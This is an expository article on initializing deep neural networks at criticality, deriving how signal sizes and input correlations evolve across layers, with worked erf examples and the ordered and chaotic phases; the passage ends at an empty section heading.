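# The principle of criticality for deep networks: keeping signals of order one across layers at initialization

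## What does it mean to keep signals of order one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function does something useful, such as telling photographs of cats from other photographs. Practitioners draw the starting values at random. A deep network applies dozens or hundreds of similar operations to an input in sequence, and the spread of the random values largely determines whether the output is enormous, usable or close to zero. The principle of criticality is a rule for choosing that spread so that signals stay roughly the same size throughout the network.

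### The network and its random start

The simplest deep architecture is the fully connected network, which also goes by the name of multilayer perceptron. Its unit is the neuron. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers coming in and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, and passes φ(z) on. Neurons that work side by side on the same incoming numbers make up a layer, and neuron i of layer ℓ+1 computes

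z_i^(ℓ+1) = b_i^(ℓ+1) + Σ_j W_ij^(ℓ+1) φ(z_j^(ℓ)).

Here b is the bias, the W's are the weights, and the sum runs over the N neurons of layer ℓ. In the first layer the raw input x_j takes the place of φ(z_j). N is the width of the layer, and the number of layers, L, is the depth of the network. The pre-activations of the last layer are the output, and the layers before it are the hidden layers. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) gives a small example with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and one output, which has 91 weights and biases in total.

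Common choices of φ include tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The error function erf has nearly the same shape as tanh and is convenient because its averages over Gaussian random inputs have closed-form expressions.

Training needs a loss E, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient is the list of derivatives of E with respect to every parameter, and gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters, over and over. To compute the gradient, the backpropagation algorithm works from the output towards the input. Write δ_i^(ℓ) for the derivative of E with respect to the pre-activation z_i^(ℓ). Then

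δ_i^(ℓ) = φ′(z_i^(ℓ)) Σ_j W_ji^(ℓ+1) δ_j^(ℓ+1),

and the derivative with respect to a single weight W_ij^(ℓ) is δ_i^(ℓ) φ(z_j^(ℓ−1)), a backward signal times a forward one. Both signals pass through the same random weights, so a bad choice of spread can spoil either.

The initial values are random because if every weight and bias started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would perform the same computation, and the layer would behave like a single neuron. Independent random draws break that symmetry. The usual distribution is a Gaussian with mean zero, though uniform distributions are also common. For wide networks, the choice hardly matters as long as the variance is the same. According to Roberts and Yaida, the difference is of order one over the width.

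### Why each weight has variance σ_w²/N

Take one neuron with N incoming numbers and square its pre-activation. The square contains N terms in which a weight multiplies itself, plus many cross terms in which two different weights multiply each other. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms average to nothing, and what remains is

mean of z² = σ_b² + N × (variance of one weight) × (mean of φ²),

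where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and the last factor is the mean square of the incoming numbers. The N on the right is the trouble. Suppose that the incoming numbers have mean square 1, the weights have variance 1 and there are no biases. A typical pre-activation is then about 10 at width 100 and about 100 at width 10,000. Giving each weight the variance σ_w²/N cancels the N, and σ_w² becomes a number that means the same thing at every width. The bias needs no such division because each neuron has only one.

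The scaling also helps by keeping pre-activations in the same range of the activation function as width grows, as Yaida (2022) points out in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*. Without it, a tanh network whose pre-activations lay in the gently curved middle at one width would have them on the flat ends at another, and lessons from a small model would not carry over to a large one. Linear functions and ReLU are the exceptions, because they have the same shape at every scale.

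### The deep linear network

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a network with no activation function, φ(z) = z, and zero biases. Such a network can only compute linear functions of its input, so it is too limited for practical use, but the rule its signals follow takes one line to derive.

Let q_ℓ be the signal size in layer ℓ, the mean square of the pre-activations there for one input. The weights of the next layer are independent of everything that came before, so the calculation above applies with φ² equal to z²:

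q_(ℓ+1) = N × (σ_w²/N) × q_ℓ = σ_w² q_ℓ.

Every layer multiplies the signal size by the same factor, σ_w², so after L layers it is (σ_w²)^L q_0, where q_0 is the mean square of the input. This formula is exact at any width as an average over random draws.

Starting from a signal size of 1, it gives:

| σ_w² | after 10 layers | after 100 layers | after 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
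| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

A ten per cent error in σ_w² is harmless over ten layers, but over a hundred it changes the mean square of the signal by four or five orders of magnitude. The typical output, which scales as the square root of the mean square, is then about 0.005 in the shrinking case and about 117 in the growing one. To keep the mean square within a factor of about 2.7 over L layers, σ_w² must be within roughly 1/L of 1, or within one per cent for a hundred layers.

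### Why exponential growth or decay obstructs learning

The targets that a network must learn to match are usually numbers of moderate size, such as 0 for "no cat" and 1 for "cat", so an output of 0.005 or 117 is a poor starting point. Roberts and Yaida add that signals that grow across layers risk numerical instability, while signals that decay erase the output's dependence on the data. The second claim is slightly too strong for a purely linear network, where multiplying the output by 200 would restore a signal that had shrunk to 0.005, if the computer had unlimited precision. With an activation function such as tanh, rescaling can't repair signals that have grown too large, because tanh maps both 20 and 40 to almost exactly 1.

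The same calculation applies to gradients. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) carries it out for networks in the linear regime with layers of equal width. Each layer multiplies the mean square of the backward signal by σ_w², just as it does for the forward signal. The gradient of a weight is the product of the two signals, so its mean square scales as σ_w² raised to nearly the depth of the network, wherever the weight sits. With σ_w² = 0.9 and a hundred layers, the mean-square gradient is about 0.00003 of its value at σ_w² = 1, and gradient descent barely changes the parameters.

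The same thing has happened in real networks. The VGG team, which built some of the deepest image-recognition networks of its time, had trouble training models with more than eight convolutional layers (a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image), so it trained a shallower model first and built on it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, traced the trouble to initialization. Researchers commonly gave every weight a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the width of the layer. In a ten-layer VGG model, the standard deviations that preserve the signal range from 0.059 in the narrowest layers to 0.021 in the widest. The shortfall compounds across layers, so the gradient is about 17,000 times too small by the time it has travelled from the tenth layer back to the second.

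Training can tolerate some decay. In the same paper, Kaiming He and colleagues trained ReLU networks with weights whose variance was too small by a factor of two, so that typical signals shrank by a factor of √2 per layer. A 22-layer model, in which signals shrank by a factor of roughly 2,000 overall, still trained, but started learning later. A 30-layer model, where the factor is above 30,000, stalled completely, while the same model with the corrected variance converged. The 22-layer and 30-layer models differed in more than depth, so these results do not establish a threshold. The correction helped by getting deep networks to train at all, but it made little difference to the final error where both versions trained. On a 14-layer model, the error rates were 33.82 and 33.90 per cent.

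### The principle and its wording

Yaida describes the principle of criticality as a prescription for tuning the initialization variances so that "signals stay of the same order for all layers". The target is a signal of order one, a term from asymptotic analysis. It means that the signal size stays between two positive constants that do not depend on depth, say 0.1 and 10, in every layer, however many layers one adds. The size does not have to equal one, so a signal size that starts at 3 and settles at 0.4 qualifies. In the linear network with σ_w² = 0.9, the signal is not of order one, because with enough layers it falls below any positive constant.

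In the same paper, Yaida also uses a coarser version, which requires hidden-layer signals to be "parametrically of order one", meaning that their size does not scale as a power of the width. The division by N ensures this. The output layer is exempt, so its initial values may be small as long as training can bring them up to order one. The paper later uses this freedom to scale hyperparameters with width.

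Roberts and Yaida use a slightly different definition. They call the variances critical when the covariance of the signals does not grow or shrink exponentially with depth. A signal whose size shrinks like 1/ℓ meets this definition, even though its size has no fixed positive lower bound. After a hundred layers it has fallen to a hundredth, which is a mild problem compared with a fall to 0.00003.

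The word "critical" comes from physics. In iron, a critical temperature separates a colder phase, where the magnetic moments of the atoms line up, from a hotter phase, where they point in random directions. Similarly, σ_w² = 1 separates signal growth from decay in the deep linear network, and it is the only value at which each layer leaves the signal size unchanged.

### Where the idea comes from

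*Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988) studied a recurrent network of N units that act on each other continuously through random connections. Time in this network plays the role that depth plays in a layered one. The paper's mean-field theory replaces the combined influence of all the other units with the statistics of that influence. The theory becomes exact as N goes to infinity, and it predicts that the network switches from a stationary state to chaos at a critical value of a gain parameter. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) calls this network prototypic and reports a general expectation that random networks compute best at or near the "edge of chaos".

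Glorot and Bengio reached a similar conclusion while investigating why plain gradient descent did so badly from random starting points. A common initialization drew each weight uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N. This gives σ_w² = 1/3, so five layers in the linear regime cut the signal size to 1/243 of its original value. For layers of equal width, they proposed σ_w² = 1 instead. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, preserving the forward signal requires a weight variance of 1/n_in and preserving the backward signal requires 1/n_out, so they compromised on 2/(n_in + n_out). Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the calculation to ReLU, which discards half the signal and therefore needs σ_w² = 2.

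The two lines of research met in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016), which applied mean-field theory to layered networks with general activation functions. A companion paper led by Maithra Raghu treated piecewise linear ones. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) then connected the theory to training, arguing that a random network can learn only if information can travel through it. Yaida credits the principle to these three papers. The textbook by Roberts and Yaida, which grew out of research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, extended it to networks of finite width. Meta AI's announcement of the book, *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), compares the infinite-width theory to the ideal gas law, a starting point that real gases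 depart from.

### What a nonlinear activation function adds

In the linear network, σ_w² determines how signals change from layer to layer, for pairs of inputs as well as single ones. For two inputs a and b, each layer multiplies the average of z_i(a) z_i(b) by σ_w², just as it multiplies the two signal sizes. The correlation c of the inputs is that average divided by the square root of the product of the two signal sizes, so the factors of σ_w² cancel and c stays the same. Two pictures with a correlation of 0.9 at the start still have a correlation of 0.9 after a hundred layers, whatever the value of σ_w².

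With a curved activation function, the factor by which a layer changes the signal size now depends on the signal size itself. The slope of erf at zero is about 1.13, so erf makes small pre-activations slightly larger, but it makes large ones smaller because it never exceeds 1. Its effect on the difference between two pre-activations also depends on their size. It maps 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.112 and 0.223, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.11, but it maps 1 and 2 to 0.84 and 0.995, which narrows the gap from 1 to 0.15.

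A network can keep every signal at order one and still be useless. If the gaps between the signals of different inputs close layer after layer, all inputs produce the same output, which has a reasonable size but doesn't depend on the input. If the gaps keep widening, two nearly identical photographs end up far apart, and what the network learns about one is of little use for the other. Poole and colleagues therefore track two quantities across layers, the signal size q of a single input and the correlation c between two inputs. A layer's kernel is the table of every input's signal size and every pair's covariance, and σ_w² and σ_b² determine how each layer turns that table into the next.

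## How does the size of one signal change with depth?

With a curved activation function, the signal size q_(ℓ+1) in one layer is a function of the size q_ℓ in the previous layer, no longer just q_ℓ times a single factor such as σ_w². Applying this function of q_ℓ repeatedly predicts the signal size at any depth.

### From one layer to the next

Hold all the pre-activations of layer ℓ fixed. The only random quantities left in layer ℓ+1 are its own weights and biases, and each new pre-activation adds them up with fixed coefficients φ(z_j). A sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. With Gaussian weights, the new pre-activations are therefore exactly Gaussian at any width, as Caesar (2026) notes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. They are also independent of one another, because no two neurons share a weight. Their mean is zero and their variance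 is

σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j^(ℓ))² + σ_b².

The average over neurons in this formula still varies from one random network to another, but in a wide layer it varies very little. The z_j are N independent draws from a Gaussian whose variance is close to q_ℓ, and an average over many independent draws lies close to its expected value. The relative error shrinks like 1/√N, so it is a few per cent at width 1,000. Replacing the average by its expected value gives the variance recursion:

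q_(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q_ℓ ζ)²] + σ_b².

Here ζ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E[...] means the average over ζ (not the loss E). For the first layer, q_1 = σ_w² q_0 + σ_b², where q_0 is the mean square of the input numbers. For φ(z) = z and no biases, the recursion reduces to q_(ℓ+1) = σ_w² q_ℓ.

Poole and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that the pre-activations of the neurons in one wide layer have the same distribution as the pre-activation of one neuron across many random networks. This assumption, called self-averaging, comes from statistical physics. It allows a calculation about averages to apply to the single network that a practitioner trains.

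### The assumptions, and the link to Gaussian processes

The derivation assumes independent weights with mean zero, and infinite width. The exact distribution of the weights hardly matters because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, require only that the weight distribution have finite variance. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves a rigorous version for quite general activation functions, under conditions on the moments of the weights. In that proof the depth stays fixed while the widths grow. The recursion therefore describes networks much wider than they are deep, and in narrower ones the small errors from each layer add up.

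Statisticians reached the same recursion by studying random networks as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and if its mean is zero, its kernel describes it completely. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer widens. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by applying the central limit theorem one layer at a time, and noted that their kernel formula was the one Poole and colleagues had found. So before training, the output of a very wide network at a given input is a Gaussian random number whose variance is the signal size in the last layer.

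### Where the size settles

A graph of q_(ℓ+1) against q_ℓ, drawn with the diagonal on which the two are equal, shows how the recursion changes the signal's size. The signal grows at the next layer where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrinks where it lies below. Where the curve crosses the diagonal, the size stays the same from layer to layer and is called a fixed point, q*.

For tanh, the curve starts at height σ_b², because tanh(0) = 0, and climbs with an initial slope of σ_w². It flattens as it goes and never rises above σ_w² + σ_b², because the square of tanh never exceeds 1. What happens next depends on the two variances:

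- **No bias, σ_w below 1.** The curve leaves the origin below the diagonal and stays there, so zero is the only fixed point. Since tanh z is never larger in magnitude than z, each layer multiplies the signal size by σ_w² or less, and the signal dies at least as fast as in the linear network.
- **No bias, σ_w above 1.** The curve leaves the origin above the diagonal and has to cross it later, because the curve is bounded and the diagonal is not. Small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the crossing. At σ_w² = 1.1, where the linear network multiplied the signal size by 14,000 over a hundred layers, the tanh network settles at about 0.05.
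- **Any bias variance above zero.** The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and because it keeps flattening it crosses only once. There is one stable, nonzero size, even for small weights, because every layer adds fresh variance through its biases.

The borderline case is σ_w = 1 with no bias. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) shows that zero is again the only fixed point, because tanh z is smaller in magnitude than z everywhere except at zero. However, the signal size approaches zero slowly. For small z, tanh² z is roughly z² − (2/3)z⁴, whose average over a Gaussian with variance q is q − 2q². The recursion is therefore q_(ℓ+1) ≈ q_ℓ − 2q_ℓ², and the signal size falls like 1/(2ℓ), to about 0.005 after a hundred layers.

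Whether the curve crosses the diagonal only once depends on its shape. A monotonic activation function does not guarantee a concave curve, meaning one that keeps flattening, although Poole and colleagues say that it does in general. For example, φ(z) = z³ is monotonic, but its average E[φ²] = 15q³ bends upwards. A fixed point is easier to guarantee for bounded activation functions, because a bounded curve that starts at or above the diagonal must meet it somewhere. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) proves that a fixed point exists for a broad class of bounded functions that includes tanh and sine, and that it is unique in some cases. Unbounded functions such as ReLU can have settings with no fixed point.

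Poole and colleagues compared the infinite-width recursion with simulated tanh networks of width 1,000, using σ_b = 0.3 and three values of σ_w. The signal sizes measured in individual networks fell close to the predicted curves. They converged to the same fixed point from different starting sizes, often within four layers.

### How fast it settles

Near a fixed point, one number describes the approach. Write the signal size as q* + δ, with δ small. The argument of φ then changes from √q* ζ to about √q* ζ + δζ/(2√q*), and φ² changes by φφ′ζδ/√q*. Averaging over ζ and multiplying by σ_w² gives the deviation in the next layer:

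δ_next = χ∥ δ, with χ∥ = (σ_w²/√q*) E[ζ φ(√q* ζ) φ′(√q* ζ)].

The factor χ∥, the parallel susceptibility, is the slope of the curve at the crossing. If it is below 1, deviations shrink, and after ℓ layers a small deviation is χ∥^ℓ times its original value. Schoenholz and colleagues express this as exponential decay, e^(−ℓ/ξ_q), with the depth scale

ξ_q = −1/ln χ∥.

This is the number of layers over which the deviation falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. The authors tested the formula by iterating the recursion for tanh from a signal size of 0.8, with σ_w² between 0.1 and 3 and σ_b² between 0.01 and 0.3, and fitting an exponential to the deviations. The fitted depth scales agreed well with the formula. Since they iterated the recursion itself, the agreement confirms the small-deviation approximation but doesn't test the assumption of infinite width. The evidence for that assumption is the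 simulation by Poole and colleagues.

Integration by parts turns the slope into a more informative form:

χ∥ = σ_w² E[φ′²] + σ_w² E[φφ″],

with all functions evaluated at √q* ζ. The term with φ′² is χ1, the factor that governs small differences between two inputs. For tanh the other term is negative, because the function bends back towards zero on both sides, so χ∥ is smaller than χ1. Schoenholz and colleagues use this to explain why the signal size settles within a few layers even at settings where differences between inputs persist for a very long time.

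The signal's size can settle more slowly than their examples suggest, because those examples all include biases. In the bias-free tanh network with σ_w² = 1.1, the slope is about 0.91 and ξ_q is about 11 layers. As σ_w² approaches 1, the slope approaches 1 and ξ_q grows without limit.

Roberts and Yaida make χ∥ = 1 one of their two conditions for criticality because they want to avoid all exponential behaviour, even an exponential approach to a reasonable size. A tanh network can't satisfy that condition at a nonzero fixed point. Its curve flattens as it crosses from above the diagonal to below it, so the slope at the crossing must be less than 1.

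### The erf network by hand

For most activation functions a computer has to evaluate the Gaussian average, but for erf it has a closed form:

E[φ²] = (2/π) arcsin(2q/(1 + 2q)).

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* credits Christopher Williams (1997) with the erf kernel for a single hidden layer. *Neural-net-induced Gaussian process regression for function approximation and PDE solution* (2018) gives a layer-to-layer version for deep networks that also covers pairs of inputs, and confirms it by numerical integration. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) derives the formula by inserting a scale factor into each of the two erfs and differentiating with respect to both factors. This leaves an ordinary Gaussian integral, and integrating its value over the two factors gives the arcsine.

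The recursion for erf is then

q_(ℓ+1) = (2σ_w²/π) arcsin(2q_ℓ/(1 + 2q_ℓ)) + σ_b²,

and differentiating it gives the slope

χ∥ = (4σ_w²/π) / ((1 + 2q*) √(1 + 4q*)).

With σ_w² = π√3/4 ≈ 1.360 and σ_b² = 1/2 − π√3/12 ≈ 0.0466, a signal size of 0.5 is a fixed point. At this size, the fraction inside the arcsine is 1/2 and the arcsine is π/6, so the average is 1/3. The next layer's signal size is therefore σ_w²/3 + σ_b² = 0.5. The slope at the fixed point is 1/2, so each layer halves a small deviation from it.

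Now start with a signal that is four times too large, q_1 = 2. The fraction is 4/5, its arcsine is 0.927, and multiplying by 2/π gives 0.590. Multiplying by 1.360 and adding 0.0466 gives q_2 = 0.850. Repeating the calculation, and doing the same from a signal that is five times too small, gives:

| Layer | Starting from 2 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.192 |
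| 3 | 0.636 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.428 |
| 6 | 0.514 | 0.462 |
| 7 | 0.507 | 0.480 |

The deviation halves at each step only near the fixed point. The first step from 2 removes more than three quarters of it, because most pre-activations in such a large signal fall where erf is nearly flat. The first step from 0.1 removes less than a quarter, because small pre-activations fall where erf is nearly straight and the layer acts almost linearly. By the last step, the deviation in both columns is close to halving. Two inputs whose signal sizes differed by a factor of 20 in the first layer differ by about 6 per cent in the seventh.

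Changing σ_w² while keeping σ_b² = 0.0466 moves the fixed point and the rate of approach:

| σ_w² | q* | χ∥ | ξ_q (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 1.360 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.40 | 1.1 |

Increasing σ_w² from 1 to 2 multiplies the final signal size by 3.4 at any depth. In the linear network, the same change multiplies it by 2 for every layer, or by about 10³⁰ over a hundred layers.

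### A steady size is not enough

With erf or tanh, φ² is never more than 1, so the signal size stays between σ_b² and σ_w² + σ_b² regardless of depth. Any nonzero bias variance therefore keeps the signal size of order one, however large or small the weights are. As a condition on size alone, the principle of criticality rules out almost no settings for these activation functions.

It even allows σ_w² = 0 with σ_b² = 0.5, where every pre-activation equals its neuron's bias. The signal size is then 0.5 in every layer, the same value that the erf network reaches at σ_w² = 1.360, but the network gives the same output for every input.

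## What happens to the difference between two inputs?

The variance recursion tracks one input at a time, so it can't show whether different inputs stay distinguishable. A second recursion tracks two inputs, a and b, through the same network and predicts their correlation c in each layer.

### The correlation recursion

Both inputs pass through the same weights and biases. Neuron i of layer ℓ+1 therefore computes z_i(a) and z_i(b) from the same random numbers, and the two results are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is the average of the product of the two sums. As with a single input, products of two different weights average to zero, which leaves

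σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j(a)) φ(z_j(b)) + σ_b².

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives this calculation line by line. The bias contributes its full variance because it is the same for both inputs.

In a wide layer, the average over neurons is close to its expected value, which is an average over two correlated Gaussians. Such a pair can be built from two independent standard Gaussians, ζ1 and ζ2:

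u_a = √q_a ζ1 and u_b = √q_b (c ζ1 + √(1 − c²) ζ2).

Here q_a and q_b are the signal sizes of the two inputs. At c = 1 the second Gaussian drops out and u_b is a rescaled copy of u_a, while at c = 0 the two are independent. Signal sizes usually settle much faster than correlations, so Poole and colleagues set both sizes to q*. Dividing the covariance by q* then gives the correlation recursion:

c_(ℓ+1) = (σ_w² E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²) / q*.

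### The fixed point at c = 1

If c = 1, then u_a and u_b are equal, and the numerator is the right-hand side of the variance recursion at its fixed point, which is q*, so the next correlation is also 1. This holds for every activation function and every pair of variances with a nonzero q*, because a network can't separate two identical inputs.

What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the recursion at c = 1. Differentiating u_b with respect to c gives √q* (ζ1 − cζ2/√(1 − c²)), and this factor multiplies φ(u_a)φ′(u_b) inside the average. Integration by parts removes each ζ by differentiating the rest of the expression with respect to it. The ζ1 term produces one average of φ′(u_a)φ′(u_b) and another of φ(u_a)φ″(u_b). The ζ2 term produces the φφ″ average again with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. The slope is therefore

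σ_w² E[φ′(u_a) φ′(u_b)],

and at c = 1 it becomes

χ1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

The decorrelation of the two inputs is ε = 1 − c. While ε is small, each layer multiplies it by χ1. If χ1 is below 1, the fixed point at c = 1 is stable and the inputs merge. If χ1 is above 1, the fixed point is unstable and the inputs separate.

χ1 also determines what happens to pairs that are far from identical, because of the curve's shape. Applying the same step twice gives the curve's second derivative, σ_w² q* E[φ″(u_a)φ″(u_b)]. For c between 0 and 1, u_a and u_b can each be written as a shared Gaussian plus an independent private one. Averaging over the private parts first turns the expectation into the mean of a square, so it can't be negative, and for a smooth nonlinear φ the curve bends upwards. If its slope at (1, 1), χ1, is 1 or less, the curve must therefore lie above the diagonal everywhere to the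 left, and every pair with a non-negative correlation moves towards c = 1. If χ1 is greater than 1, the curve passes below the diagonal just before c = 1 and crosses it exactly once further left, at a correlation c* that attracts all these pairs.

### χ1 as a stretch factor

The same number comes out of a calculation with distances. Let the pre-activations of two inputs in one layer differ by small amounts δ_j. The activations then differ by about φ′(z_j)δ_j, and the difference at neuron i of the next layer is

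Σ_j W_ij φ′(z_j) δ_j.

The bias has cancelled. The numbers W_ij φ′(z_j) form the layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Squaring the sum and averaging over the weights gives

σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² δ_j².

If the small differences point in a random direction unrelated to the signal, the average equals E[φ′²] times the mean of δ_j². One layer therefore multiplies the mean squared difference by σ_w² E[φ′²], which is χ1. The two derivations agree because two inputs of size q* have a mean squared difference of 2q*(1 − c) = 2q*ε, so the mean squared difference and ε change by the same factor.

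Combette and colleagues call χ1 the perpendicular susceptibility. It describes what happens to a small change at right angles to the signal, which turns the signal without changing its length, while χ∥ describes what happens to a change in length.

### Order, chaos and the edge between them

The value of χ1 divides the possible settings into two phases:

- **Ordered phase, χ1 below 1.** Nearby inputs merge, and c* = 1.
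- **Chaotic phase, χ1 above 1.** Nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches some c* below 1.

The boundary, where χ1 = 1, is the edge of chaos. There a layer preserves small distances to first order.

Combette and colleagues add a third case, bias-free networks in which the signal dies out, such as tanh networks with σ_w up to 1. In these networks, the correlation in the limit is zero divided by zero. Bias-free tanh networks with σ_w above 1 are chaotic.

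Poole and colleagues mapped the phases of tanh networks in the plane of σ_w and σ_b. The edge of chaos is at σ_w = 1 when σ_b = 0 and moves to larger σ_w as σ_b increases. The bias cancels from the difference between two inputs, so it affects χ1 only through q*. Increasing σ_b raises q*, which pushes more pre-activations onto the flat ends of tanh, where φ′ is small. Keeping χ1 at 1 then requires a larger σ_w.

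At a fixed bias, the network passes through three regimes as σ_w increases. Poole and colleagues illustrate them with σ_b = 0.3:

- With small weights, the shared biases dominate and any two inputs converge.
- Once χ1 exceeds 1, the fixed point at c = 1 loses its stability and a new one appears below it. For this bias, Caesar's calculations put the crossing at σ_w² ≈ 1.95. The weights and the nonlinearity pull inputs apart while the biases pull them together, and c* falls as σ_w grows.
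- With very large weights, the biases hardly matter. Poole and colleagues describe the inputs as becoming orthogonal, with c* = 0.

The last value is approximate. If two inputs have zero correlation in one layer of a tanh network, their shared biases give them a correlation of σ_b²/q* in the next. With σ_b = 0.3, c* is still about 0.003 at σ_w² = 100, and c* is exactly zero only without bias.

### The erf network in each phase

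For erf, the average over two Gaussians has a closed form, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives it with random signs. The value erf(x) equals the average sign of x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with variance 1/2. The average of erf(u_a)erf(u_b) is therefore the average product of two signs, those of u_a and u_b after each has received its own independent noise. The noise raises both variances from q* to q* + 1/2 and leaves the covariance at q*c, so the noisy values have correlation ρ = 2q*c/(1 + 2q*). Two Gaussians with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The average product is then 1 − 2arccos(ρ)/π, or (2/π) arcsin ρ, and the recursion becomes

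c_(ℓ+1) = [(2σ_w²/π) arcsin(2q*c_ℓ/(1 + 2q*)) + σ_b²] / q*.

Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, also give the average of the product of the two derivatives. For two inputs of size q*, it is (4/π)/√((1 + 2q*)² − 4q*²c²). Setting c = 1 reduces the expression under the root to 1 + 4q*, so

χ1 = (4σ_w²/π) / √(1 + 4q*).

At σ_w² = π√3/4 and σ_b² = 1/2 − π√3/12, the signal size settles at exactly 0.5. The root is then √3, the factor 4σ_w²/π is also √3, and χ1 is exactly 1. This setting therefore lies on the edge of chaos. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, give the whole edge for erf in closed form:

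σ_b² = (16σ_w⁴ − π²)/(4π²) − (2σ_w²/π) arcsin((16σ_w⁴ − π²)/(16σ_w⁴ + π²)).

With σ_w² = π√3/4, the term 16σ_w⁴ is 3π², so the first fraction is 1/2, the arcsine is π/6, and the formula gives the bias variance above. Along the edge, the required σ_b² rises from 0 at σ_w² = π/4 ≈ 0.785, where the edge starts, to 0.609 at σ_w² = 2.356.

Doshi and colleagues also located the edge empirically for several architectures, using fully connected networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons. They estimated χ1 from the derivatives of one late layer with respect to the layer before it, and the boundaries they found were close to the infinite-width predictions.

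Keeping σ_b² at 0.0466 and changing only the weights gives one setting in each phase and one on the edge:

| σ_w² | q* | χ∥ | χ1 | c* | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.56 | 0.874 | 1 | ordered |
| 1.360 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | edge of chaos |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.40 | 1.157 | 0.415 | chaotic |

A pair of inputs with correlation 0.9 passes through each network, and both signals start at size q*. The last column follows a second pair, which starts with correlation zero, through the chaotic network.

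| Layers passed | Ordered | Edge | Chaotic | Chaotic, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.748 | 0.286 |
| 15 | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.661 | 0.340 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.924 | 0.586 | 0.370 |

In the ordered network, ε falls by a factor of about 16, from 0.1 to 0.0064. Multiplying by 0.874 twenty times predicts a factor of about 15, so the small-distance rule works well even for this pair. In the chaotic network, ε grows to 0.414, while the rule predicts 1.86. The rule fails because ε soon stops being small and the curve bends towards c*.

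Meanwhile, the signal size in each network stays at its starting value of 0.281, 0.5 or 0.960 through all twenty layers, so someone who monitored only signal size would see no problem in any of the three networks.

### Why correlations settle slowly

In their tanh simulations, Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to approach their fixed point, while signal sizes take about 4. The correlation curve lies much closer to the diagonal than the size curve, so each layer moves the correlation a smaller distance toward its fixed point. The simulated networks closely followed the predicted correlations.

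In the erf network, too, the signal size converges much faster than the correlation. Near the fixed point of the ordered setting, each layer multiplies a deviation in the signal size by 0.56 and a deviation in the correlation by 0.874, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 8 layers for the size and about 34 for the correlation. In the chaotic setting, the slope of the correlation curve at c* is 0.906, so the same reduction takes 47 layers for the correlation and 5 for the size. Setting both signal sizes to q* in the correlation recursion is therefore a good approximation at these settings after the first few layers.

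### Transient chaos

In dynamical systems theory, chaos describes behaviour over unlimited time, in which any gap between two starting points, however small, eventually grows to full size. A feedforward network has only L layers, so it can multiply a small squared distance by at most about χ1^L. Poole and colleagues call this transient chaos.

In the chaotic erf network, twenty layers multiply a small squared distance by about 19. Two inputs that start with ε = 10⁻⁶, such as two copies of a photograph with slightly different noise, have an ε of about 0.00002 after the twentieth layer and are still almost identical. They need roughly a hundred layers to move as far apart as the pair in the table. A network in the chaotic phase can therefore still produce nearly the same output for very similar inputs if it is shallow enough. The finite growth also affects how complex a function a random network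 can compute.

### What each phase does to information

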